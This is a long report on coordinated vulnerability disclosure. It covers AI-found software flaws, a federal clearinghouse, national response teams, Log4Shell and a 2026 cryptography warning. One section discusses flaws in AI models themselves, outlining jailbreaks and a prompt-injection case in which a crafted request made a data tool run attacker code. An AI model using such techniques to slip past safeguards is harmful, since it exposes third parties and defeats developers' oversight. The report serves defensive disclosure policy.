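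The 12% figure is a little unfair to maintainers, because many of the reports were recent and still within Anthropic's 90-day limit. The flaws reported by 22 May are a better test, since that limit had passed for all of them by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, maintainers would have fixed less than 40% of the group in more than five months. By comparison, vendors fixed about 85% of Project Zero's flaws within 90 days. Much of that difference is probably because Project Zero often reports to large companies with paid security staff, whereas many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes, and it has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the May group may have been somewhat smaller.

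Maintainers seem to put dangerous flaws first. According to Techzine, they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported by May. One of these was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

Candidate flaws also queue before they reach maintainers. Claude had produced 37,966 of them by November, and six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers would probably choose not to fix. Only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws had gone to maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers wanted the raw findings. That left about 28,000 candidates that no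 outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received.

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in its reporting. Direct reporting avoids that limit but shifts some of the checking to maintainers, who have less time for it than anyone else in the process. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports by November, nearly six times the number they had patched. Anthropic said in May that designing and deploying patches was part of the bottleneck, along with triage and reporting. The dashboard counts a patch as soon as maintainers release it, even if users have not installed it yet.

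The public lists of flaws were under strain before Mythos. New CVE records rose from about 18,000 in 2020 to about 48,000 in 2025, and NIST no longer analyses every one for its National Vulnerability Database. Anthropic's findings had added only 230 CVE numbers by November, along with 503 advisories on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A CVE number for each of the 5,087 reported flaws would add about a tenth to the 2025 total, and the unreviewed candidates could add several times as much. Some maintainers issue a fix without an advisory, which keeps the lists shorter, but users may never learn that the update matters.

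### The dispute over the clearinghouse

Critics and supporters mostly agree that there are too many flaws to fix, but they disagree about whether a federal clearinghouse would help and which of its tasks are worth doing.

Moussouris sees most value in the sorting. She told Cybersecurity Dive that a body which checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected "would convert AI noise into defensive signal". Anthropic's experience supports her point about duplicates. Three of its totals fell between October and November, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of its reports repeated its own earlier findings. Several companies that cannot see one another's records will presumably send maintainers the same flaw more often than one company with a single record of its work.

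Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, saw less value in validation. He called the concern "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. The 94% confirmation rate, up from just under 91% in May, fits his view. But the firms give priority to flaws rated high or critical, so the remaining candidates may be less reliable, and even a correct report takes time to confirm. Lorenc thought the government could help most by telling people about a flaw and then what to do about it.

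Ranking patches is hard to centralise. A government does know things that software maintainers do not, such as which industries foreign hackers are trying to break into, and it can warn operators. But CISA's directive on patch priorities for federal agencies uses four criteria, and Moussouris argues that at least two of them depend on the organisation, so no single ranking could be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. The clearinghouse could supply information about threats and leave each organisation to rank its own patches.

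Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, so researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. This limits the information the clearinghouse receives, and it can prevent wasted effort only among its members. Moussouris thought a realistic aim would be to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Lorenc expected finders to come to it only when a flaw needed national coordination. CERT/CC already works this way, but Gold Eagle would then hear about only a small part of the problem it was set up to solve.

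It is uncertain whether CERT/CC could handle even that part. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute, which houses the centre, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to rank incoming reports before staff saw them. Moussouris said CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or months for review. Such delays would cause problems under the centre's 45-day rule. If the centre accepted thousands of cases and maintainers kept fixing flaws at the present rate, it would have to publish many unpatched flaws or abandon the rule, so it would more likely turn most cases away.

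Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a firm that secures AI-written code, rejected the arrangement. He argued that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, and that the administration had then hollowed out the agency and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild those partnerships. He also thought the private sector was already "doing a great job".

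Moussouris objected to the Treasury's leadership on similar grounds. She argued that researchers and vendors had spent decades learning to trust CERT/CC and CISA, while the Treasury had no such relationships and no history of coordinating disclosure. Her argument is strongest for independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, who make up much of the field. Banks may see it differently, since they already deal with the Treasury.

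Administration officials defend Gold Eagle by arguing that AI has made it possible to find flaws in unprecedented numbers, and that attackers will do so if defenders do not. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that small operators such as local governments cannot find or interpret these flaws themselves, and that a shared source would give them some of what large companies already have. Defenders clearly need to move quickly. In March the security firm Mandiant reported that, on average, exploits were appearing a week before the patches that would have stopped them.

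### Storing unpatched flaws in one place

Any clearinghouse that works well will collect a store of serious unpatched flaws. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into a thousand organisations when one "bug jackpot" would do. The danger increases with the backlog, because if patches took a few days, the store would be small and its contents would soon lose their value, but at the rates on Anthropic's dashboard it would keep growing. The government's own security record adds to the concern. Moussouris cites a case in which CISA's access keys to a cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months.

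Anthropic already holds a similar store of flaws, as do the large software vendors for their own products. A federal copy would therefore add a target without removing the others. Unlike the existing stores, it would combine flaws from many finders in many vendors' software, so one break-in could expose them together.

To allow some outside scrutiny without spreading the details, Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw, a short string of characters computed from the full record of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string, and changing a single character of the record would produce a different string. After the embargo the company releases the record, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had that finding, in that form, when it posted the string. The public ledger held 7,349 entries in November. The method lets outsiders check a company's account of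 what it knew and when, but it warns nobody until the embargo ends.

### Private rivals and the programme's present state

Three private projects started at almost the same time as Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates the disclosure of flaws in open-source software, Chainguard's Athena manages findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, sells fixes. Lightwell comes closest to the stage with the worst backlog, but only for paying customers. Moussouris noted that the federal programme, which is meant to reduce duplication, overlaps with all three. Lorenc, who has a commercial stake because his company owns Athena, hoped that they would work together, with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

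A finder in 2026 could thus report the same flaw to its maintainer, CERT/CC, CISA, Gold Eagle or a private hub. The choice affects who gets warned, because each recipient knows different people to alert. In 1988 many people did not know whom to call, and having too many options could leave a finder almost as unsure.

By early September, according to CISA, Gold Eagle had begun filtering flaw reports before they reached VINCE. CISA switched to VINCE-NT on 17 September, which may shift some of the work from CERT/CC's analysts to CISA, an agency Stamos considers depleted. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that CISA was also ending its weekly bulletins of new flaws. A complete list had become less useful to companies than advice on which flaws to fix first.

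Since September, there has been little public evidence of what the clearinghouse has achieved. Moussouris had urged the government to start measuring, before the programme had any effect, how many flaws maintainers fixed, how long they took and how often the same flaws returned. She warned that without this baseline nobody could tell whether the programme had helped.

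## Applying flaw disclosure to AI models

Gold Eagle sorts flaws that AI models find in other people's software, but AI products also have flaws of their own. Some are ordinary bugs in the programs that train, store or run a model, and coordinated disclosure handles them much like any other bug. Others are in the trained model's behaviour, and coordinated disclosure is poorly suited to them.

A CERT/CC note of 3 April 2025 covered several flaws in PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training models. Maintainers can patch flaws like these in the usual way. An earlier note, of 11 February, covered a flaw in a data-analysis tool called PandasAI. This one was closer to the border between software flaws and flaws in a model's behaviour. An attacker could word a request to the tool's language model so that the tool ran the attacker's code. The damage came from an ordinary program that ran whatever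 the model wrote, and a maintainer can restrict what that program runs however the model behaves.

On 25 April CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked against several companies' AI services. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce material that its safeguards should block. Neither jailbreak resulted from a programming mistake that someone could correct. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) suggested calling such a problem a flaw, meaning unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that the developer set for the model. A model flaw is a lasting weakness that may contribute to a control incident, which is an event.

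### Where a model differs from a program

The assumptions behind CERT/CC's vulnerability reports are all less reliable for flaws in AI models. When CERT/CC sends a vendor a report, it can normally assume that the vendor can reproduce the flaw and is responsible for fixing it, that a patch will remove the flaw, and that customers can install the patch. It also assumes that a few weeks of secrecy will do more good than harm.

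Flaws are harder to reproduce in language models because the models are probabilistic. A model writes an answer in small pieces, computing a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth.

Suppose a request gets a forbidden answer once in 100 tries on average. An analyst at the company who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report. An attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Checking a repair also takes many tries. If 300 tries after the repair produce no forbidden answers, the analyst can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%.

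A single bad answer is also weak evidence, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed message is not useful but a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is. They also point out that most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version is answering. Once the company changes the model, the person who found the flaw can no longer reproduce the old behaviour, and may be unable to tell whether the company fixed the flaw or an unrelated update hid it.

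Ownership of a flaw is unclear because the same flaw can affect many developers' models. Developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods to teach models what to refuse, and sometimes build on a model another company released. These similarities probably explain why an input that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats others. The DNS flaw of 2008 also affected many companies' products, but engineers could agree on one change to how every server sent its queries, whereas model developers have no shared design to change.

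Even a flaw in one product may have several possible owners. If a travel company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault might lie in the company's instructions to the model, in the model itself, or in the filter that should have caught the answer. *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 position paper, lists the ownership of vulnerabilities as an unresolved problem. It goes further than most work on the subject in arguing that attempts to adapt existing processes to AI security reporting are "doomed to fail".

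It is often unclear what counts as fixing a flaw in an AI model. A programmer can replace a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and usually no small group of them is "the flaw". A developer can train the model further, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit what it can do in a product. These measures usually make the bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out, and a strict filter will also block some legitimate requests. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, quotes Google's explanation that "fully mitigating" jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". The economists who measured the effect of disclosure on software vendors could use the date of the patch, but a model flaw may have only a failure rate that falls over time.

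Installing a fix is easiest when the model runs on its developer's own servers, although products that depend on an older version may lag behind. Once the developer has released the weights, it cannot delete or alter other people's copies. It can publish a safer version, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to switch. Unlike a software patch, which usually protects the person who installs it, a change to a model's safeguards often protects other people from the user.

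Keeping a model flaw secret for a time sometimes helps. Cattell and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days, as they might have with a browser bug. An embargo could do harm with other flaws, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to people with a mental illness. Attackers gain little from news of that flaw, while users and their families can act on it at once.

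The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, adopted in August 2026 treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently. Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days. For what it calls behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech, it decides case by case, based on whether a fix is feasible and whether secrecy would help the public. It may also withhold details indefinitely if they would mainly help malicious people, particularly for released models that nobody can patch. CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period would be too long for some of these flaws and far too short for others.

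Transluce's categories are hard to keep separate. Its definition of a security vulnerability requires that a specific, feasible fix exist, but its examples include universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. If Google is right about jailbreaks, some of these would not meet the definition. Transluce probably includes them because they are so dangerous, which is a sensible reason to warn the developer early but does not make them easier to fix.

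### CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team

In November 2023 the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, formed an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The team analyses and responds to threats and security incidents arising from AI and machine learning, and leads research on handling them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports that the institute's researchers had concluded in summer 2023 that such a team was urgently needed. It works with sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security Departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. Like CERT/CC in 1988, AISIRT began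 with government backing and a mission to coordinate people outside its control.

CERT/CC describes some of the difficulties of this work in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, a list that grew out of a study of Internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015. Even the developers of an AI system often cannot observe what happens inside it. Companies build other firms' models into their products as opaque files, which they may be unable to examine for flaws. New vendors of all kinds are often surprised that outsiders report flaws, and analysts repeat decades-old arguments while the vendor moves from denial towards acceptance. When CERT/CC talked with AI developers, it found it unclear what disclosure rules they expected or what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

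### Whether CVE numbers fit model behaviour

Each CVE number refers to a vulnerability, which the programme defines as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) examines what would happen if flaws in machine learning received these numbers.

CVE numbers were assigned inconsistently at first. A flaw in Proofpoint's email filter that let an outsider learn enough to build a working copy of its model received one. When researchers found a way to get malicious files past the model in Cylance's antivirus product, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw received no CVE number, although missing malicious files is arguably the worse failure in a security product.

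The argument for numbering model flaws is that a flaw's effects matter more than its mechanism. Customers whose data is leaked are in the same position whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. Numbers would also give everyone who builds on a model a shared way to refer to its flaws, as software users already have.

One objection to treating flaws in AI models as security vulnerabilities is that a model may do serious harm, for example by giving racist answers or bad medical advice, without compromising any computer's security. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability more broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, but this covers such answers only if a rule about what a chatbot may say is a security policy. Another objection is that CVE records tell customers which versions of a product need an update, which is of little use if the developer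 changes the model on its own servers without announcing a version. The records work better for released weights, which developers cannot recall, because a customer can check exactly which file it has.

### What developers will accept from outsiders

Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Piao and colleagues checked whether AI vendors' programmes cover model flaws. As of August 2025, 36% of the 264 vendors had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among the companies that make the underlying models, only 8% had no channel, and nearly half mentioned AI.

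The vendors that mentioned AI flaws accepted some kinds much more often than others. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded six of these kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (getting a model to obey an attacker's planted text) | 10 | 4 |
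| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors seem readiest to accept flaws that hurt them or their customers. Google excludes jailbreaks partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session". That is true of the computer system, but if the user wants instructions for hurting someone, the likely victim is a third person who has no account with the company. An AI warning system would need to pass on discoveries of this kind, but an outsider who makes one may find the vendor's main reporting route closed.

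Vendors gave several other reasons for exclusion. Eight said the problem had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five, including Meta, objected that such flaws were not reproducible. Two said they could not patch the problem. In some cases, vendors rejected reports because model flaws lack the features that make software flaws manageable.

Some companies accept reports of issues that their bounties exclude. Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and Anthropic invites reports of any safety concern about its Claude models. Five of the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues rated most supportive ran dedicated channels for AI. Separate channels let a company send reports to people who understand models, but the finder has to work out which channel to use. The researchers also compared the vendors' policies with 320 public AI incidents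 and found that most of the incidents concerned content safety, where vendors' coverage was weakest.

### Proposals for an AI disclosure process

Cattell and colleagues proposed judging each model against its own documentation, because no single definition of a flaw would suit every model. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits. Under the proposal, the card would state the intended purpose and list the known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year. Someone reporting a flaw would submit example inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The same output could be a flaw in a chatbot for children but acceptable in an unfinished model that other companies will adapt.

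The weakness of this proposal is that a developer could keep awkward behaviour out of scope by leaving it out of the card. To limit this, the proposal would also cover any use of the model that becomes common, even if the developer never planned for it. It does not specify exactly how common a use would have to be.

If the developer rejected a report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential evidence such as the developer's own test results showing that the finder had picked unrepresentative samples. This would differ considerably from software disclosure, in which a finder whose report the vendor rejects may have little choice but to publish and argue in public. The system would also store the examples from each accepted report and rerun them on later versions, because retraining a model can undo a fix. A pilot has been announced, but the proposal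 leaves open who would choose and pay the panel. Because joining would be voluntary, the developers most likely to lose appeals would have the least reason to take part.

A year later, 34 researchers, including specialists in law and security, published a broader set of proposals, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find flaws report them to nobody, or to only one developer when several have the same problem. The group wanted a standard report form that would record the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violated. For flaws in what a model writes, the form would also record how often the bad output appears, so that a triage team would know how many times to try reproducing the flaw before dismissing the report.

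The group also asked developers for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a company could read these clauses broadly enough to prohibit ordinary testing. The group argued that developers should also pay for reports of safety flaws, since existing bounties often cover only security.

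The last proposal was an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone able to act on it, including developers, suppliers of training data and the sites that host models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports the idea and describes how reports could carry tags, with organisations subscribing to the tags that concern them. Meta might follow reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency might follow reports that affect cybersecurity.

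A centre of this kind would risk leaks, as the Spectre and Meltdown embargo did. The risk may last longer for models, because some of their flaws will never be completely fixed. Katie Moussouris's objection to storing unpatched flaws in one place is therefore stronger here.

### What has changed since the proposals

The standard form now exists. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe an open-source reporting website that they designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product,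 but most forms recorded only the model's name.

The FLARE-AI reporting site has six required fields. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw, so the site directs those reporters to the proper authorities and does not pass on their reports. For all other flaws, it produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. Reporters can download the report or have the site send it to the developers, government agencies and incident databases they choose. By default the site keeps no copy, which avoids building up a central store of flaws.

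The group has not created the new coordination centre, but CERT/CC has taken on part of its role. Carnegie Mellon University announced in July 2026, in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, that FLARE-AI can send reports into VINCE. CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review the reports and, if a case warrants it, arrange disclosure among the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute who leads AISIRT's work, said the staff could also issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes. So someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models can ask an established coordinator to contact all five. It is still unclear which model behaviours will qualify for a CVE number, and CERT/CC already receives more software reports than it can take on.

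FLARE-AI's designers had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, and as a result they corrected confusing terms and added missing options. They have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to handle them faster. A better form also does not make developers share the reports they receive. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

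Not all vendors promise legal protection, known as safe harbour, to people who look for flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other policies they collected. Only about a fifth of all 264 vendors, including those with no policy, offered it. The promises also vary in scope, and one that covers people looking for security holes may not cover someone testing whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm.

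*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, covers ten state bills on advanced AI, four of them already law. None contained a safe harbour for researchers who use an advanced model to test systems they have permission to test. Disclose.io is concerned that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests that look like hacking, though it does not expect the bills to make authorised testing illegal. Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing the concern, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation.

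Evaluators have some leverage over developers. Under its August policy, Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Such a developer could learn of a flaw in its model at the same time as the public.

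## How national response teams turn reports into warnings

CERT/CC works mainly with vendors and the people who find software flaws, but a national response team also has to reach the hospitals, water companies and government offices that run the flawed software, often while attackers are already using the flaw.

### From a report to a warning

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets deadlines for firms to report incidents and requires each member state to have at least one response team with staff available at all times. The team must have several ways of receiving messages and contacting others, with no single point of failure. This guards against a problem seen in 1988, when sites that left the Internet to escape the Morris worm lost access to the fixes. Teams must also issue early warnings and help victims who ask. They may scan public-facing systems for weaknesses, provided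 they do no damage.

A report usually reaches a duty officer by telephone or web form. The officer has to find out whether an attack is still going on and get evidence, such as a server's record of connections or a copy of a suspicious file. Analysts then compare the evidence with reports from other victims, security companies and foreign teams. A badly configured printer may be the cause of a single odd connection, but if four companies report connections to the same address on the same night, they probably have the same attacker.

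The team then decides whom to tell. It can telephone the victims it knows about, send a restricted notice to one industry or publish an advisory. An advisory reaches the most people, but the attackers can read it too, and they may change their methods once they know they have been noticed. A few teams can issue orders, usually only to government bodies.

### CISA's advisories and orders

Congress created CISA in 2018 from an existing branch of the Department of Homeland Security. Most of its warnings are advice. An advisory typically describes how a group of attackers works, lists the signs it leaves behind and says what to change.

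CISA also keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its staff add a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of an attack, and users can do something about it, such as install a patch. The list held about 1,500 flaws at the end of 2025, a small fraction of all those with CVE numbers, so a company that cannot patch everything can start there. Because flaws are listed only after an attack, the warning comes too late for the first victims.

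CISA issues its binding directives under a federal law that exempts the military and intelligence agencies. The directive that created the list, in November 2021, generally gave agencies two weeks to fix newly numbered flaws and six months to fix older ones. Many private firms follow the list too. Bitsight, a company that scans the Internet for unpatched systems, found in 2024 that organisations took a median of about 174 days to fix flaws on the list and 621 days to fix others. Listed flaws tend to be better known, so the list explains only part of that gap.

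Finding the owner of a vulnerable system can be as hard as finding the system. A scan might find the controls of a water pump at an IP address with no name attached. Since 2021, CISA has been able to subpoena the Internet provider for the customer's identity so that CISA staff can call to warn the customer.

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA set up in 2021, puts the agency's analysts in direct contact with analysts at large technology and security companies. These companies often see an attack before any government does, because they run the networks and security software that attackers encounter.

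### Teams in Britain, Japan and the European Union

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It can draw on secret intelligence and on GCHQ's mathematicians, and it hears quickly from allied agencies. Companies that report to it have to accept that its parent agency also breaks into computers abroad.

Japan splits the handling of software flaws between two organisations. JPCERT/CC, founded in 1996, is an independent non-profit with government funding and no regulatory power. Since 2004 a separate public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, has received reports of flaws, and JPCERT/CC has dealt with the vendors. The two publish the results on a shared website.

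The European Union has kept its national teams and linked them in a network, first set up under a 2016 directive. The network also includes CERT-EU, which protects the Union's own institutions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat. Members exchange information and can coordinate their response to cross-border incidents, but the network cannot order a national team to warn anyone.

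### How teams vouch for one another

A duty officer in Tokyo who sees an attack coming from a Polish university needs to know whom in Poland to call, and whether that person will keep the details private. FIRST, the association that response teams formed after the second worm in 1989, helps with both. To join, a team needs two members to sponsor it, and a sponsor normally visits to see how the team works and protects confidential material.

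This vouching covers a team's competence and discretion but not the conduct of its government, and politics has cut members off from the network more than once. FIRST suspended the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and in March 2022 it suspended its members in Russia and Belarus. Other teams then lost a formal channel to colleagues in Russia, where many criminal hackers live.

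Many teams also keep their distance from police and intelligence agencies. A victim who wants help restoring its systems may not want a criminal inquiry, and a researcher who reports a flaw does not want a spy agency to use it. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not use response teams for malicious activity or attack those of other states.

A court can order a response team to hand over data even if the team keeps apart from the police. In 2014 researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, used Defense Department funding to find a way to identify users of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The FBI obtained results by subpoena and used them in at least one prosecution, as a federal judge confirmed in 2016. Anyone who sends a team sensitive information has to allow for this, whatever the team intends.

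### Log4Shell

The largest recent test of this system was the warning about Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging tool Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives dates for each stage.

In July 2013 the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted a feature, written by a member of the public, that let the program fetch data from other computers. The feature also let attackers run their own code on the computer if they could get a chosen piece of text into a log. The danger went unnoticed for eight years. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught it, but the volunteers had no money for one.

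On 24 November 2021 the engineer at Alibaba needed only one email to report the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. The email included an explanation, the location of the faulty code and a working demonstration. Checking the report was also quick, because anyone with a test machine could run the demonstration and see the result.

Apache judged an embargo impractical for such a widely used tool. Its volunteers also write their code in public, so the first proposed fixes were visible on 29 November. They added the fix to Log4j's code on 5 December and prepared a trial version the next day, without an advisory. An observant attacker could have worked out the flaw from the fix. One technology company later found activity from 1 and 2 December that looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Board, which also examined classified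 information, found no evidence of other attacks before the flaw became public.

On 9 December a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, used the messaging service WeChat to post a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The Board thought BoundaryX might have learned of the flaw from the trial version, but the company did not answer the Board's questions. The Alibaba engineer alerted Apache, which hurried out the finished update on 10 December. CISA published a statement the same day telling people to install it.

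CISA's first public warning came 16 days after the report and a day after the attack method appeared. Many of the security staff the Board interviewed had first heard the news on Twitter. CISA was more useful over the following two weeks, when the hard part was finding out which products contained Log4j. Apache had no list of users, and many companies did not know they were using the tool because it came inside somebody else's software.

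On 13 December CISA opened a web page of guidance and a public catalogue of affected products, with help from the Dutch national team and an independent researcher. Through the JCDC it received 17 analyses from member companies days before the companies published them. It set up chat channels where company and government analysts could compare findings. It also shared some outside material it had not had time to verify, and told readers to check it for themselves. On 17 December an emergency directive gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. CISA, the FBI, NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued a joint advisory on 22 December.

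Acting on the warning was again the slowest step. Five days after the flaw became public, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Researchers studying Log4j more closely found more flaws, and Apache released further updates on 14, 18 and 28 December, so some organisations had to repeat the work three times. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about 16 years of work for one person. Organisations that already had an inventory of their software did best. Israel's national team combined its own scans with an inventory and data from Internet providers to find exposed systems.

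The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. By July 2022, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw, and attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The warning may have helped, but the Board could not tell how much. Nobody had reliable figures on attacks, because many victims did not look for them and reporting was mostly voluntary.

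China's government told the Board that Alibaba had notified the country's industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after the engineer wrote to Apache. Chinese rules give vendors 48 hours to notify the ministry. The Board asked whether the ministry had punished Alibaba but received no answer. It worried that such a penalty would discourage other engineers in China from reporting flaws privately to the people who can fix them.

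### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Board in 2021. Its members were officials and industry experts, and it borrowed its method from accident investigation in fields such as transport, where investigators look for lessons instead of assigning blame. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, so the nearly 80 organisations and individuals it dealt with for the Log4j review all took part voluntarily. Its 2024 review of a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

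In January 2025, within two days of President Trump's inauguration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The department said it wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and had published nothing about it.

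The Board's members worked only part-time, and some came from companies that competed with those under review. But its work supplied most of the dates in the account of Log4Shell above. Without such a body, the public account of a warning depends largely on what the companies and agencies involved choose to release.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Log4Shell was easy to demonstrate and could be patched, but a warning five years later was about a problem that outsiders could not check and no patch could remove.

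Much of the encryption that protects websites, payments and software updates relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. If someone finds a shortcut to solving one of these problems, every program that relies on it becomes weaker, however well it is written. The only remedy is to switch to a method that uses different mathematics. Governments had already been urging a switch to such methods, known as post-quantum standards, because a large quantum computer could break several of the older ones.

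In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses of this kind in some current cryptography. Both companies told the US government before the public. Anthropic (2026) published their joint account on 5 December. The companies had coordinated closely with the government on what to disclose and when, and they declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The first two of the five steps, noticing and reporting, seem to have worked. Without the dates, outsiders cannot measure how long the later steps took.

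On 2 December, NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*, The Record). On the same day, NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the call.

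The two messages are compatible, because NSA was addressing people who must keep secrets for decades, and foreign agencies are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. But some readers thought the messages contradicted each other, and a summary in *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) describes NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government. A hospital's computer manager had no simple way to tell which message applied to the hospital.

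An unrelated announcement by Anthropic added to the confusion. On 30 November it had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards, which outside cryptographers judged to be no threat to anything in use. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the secret discovery was a different one and affected algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He would not name the algorithms. Later that day NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, said it remained confident in the post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. It did not name the weakened algorithms either.

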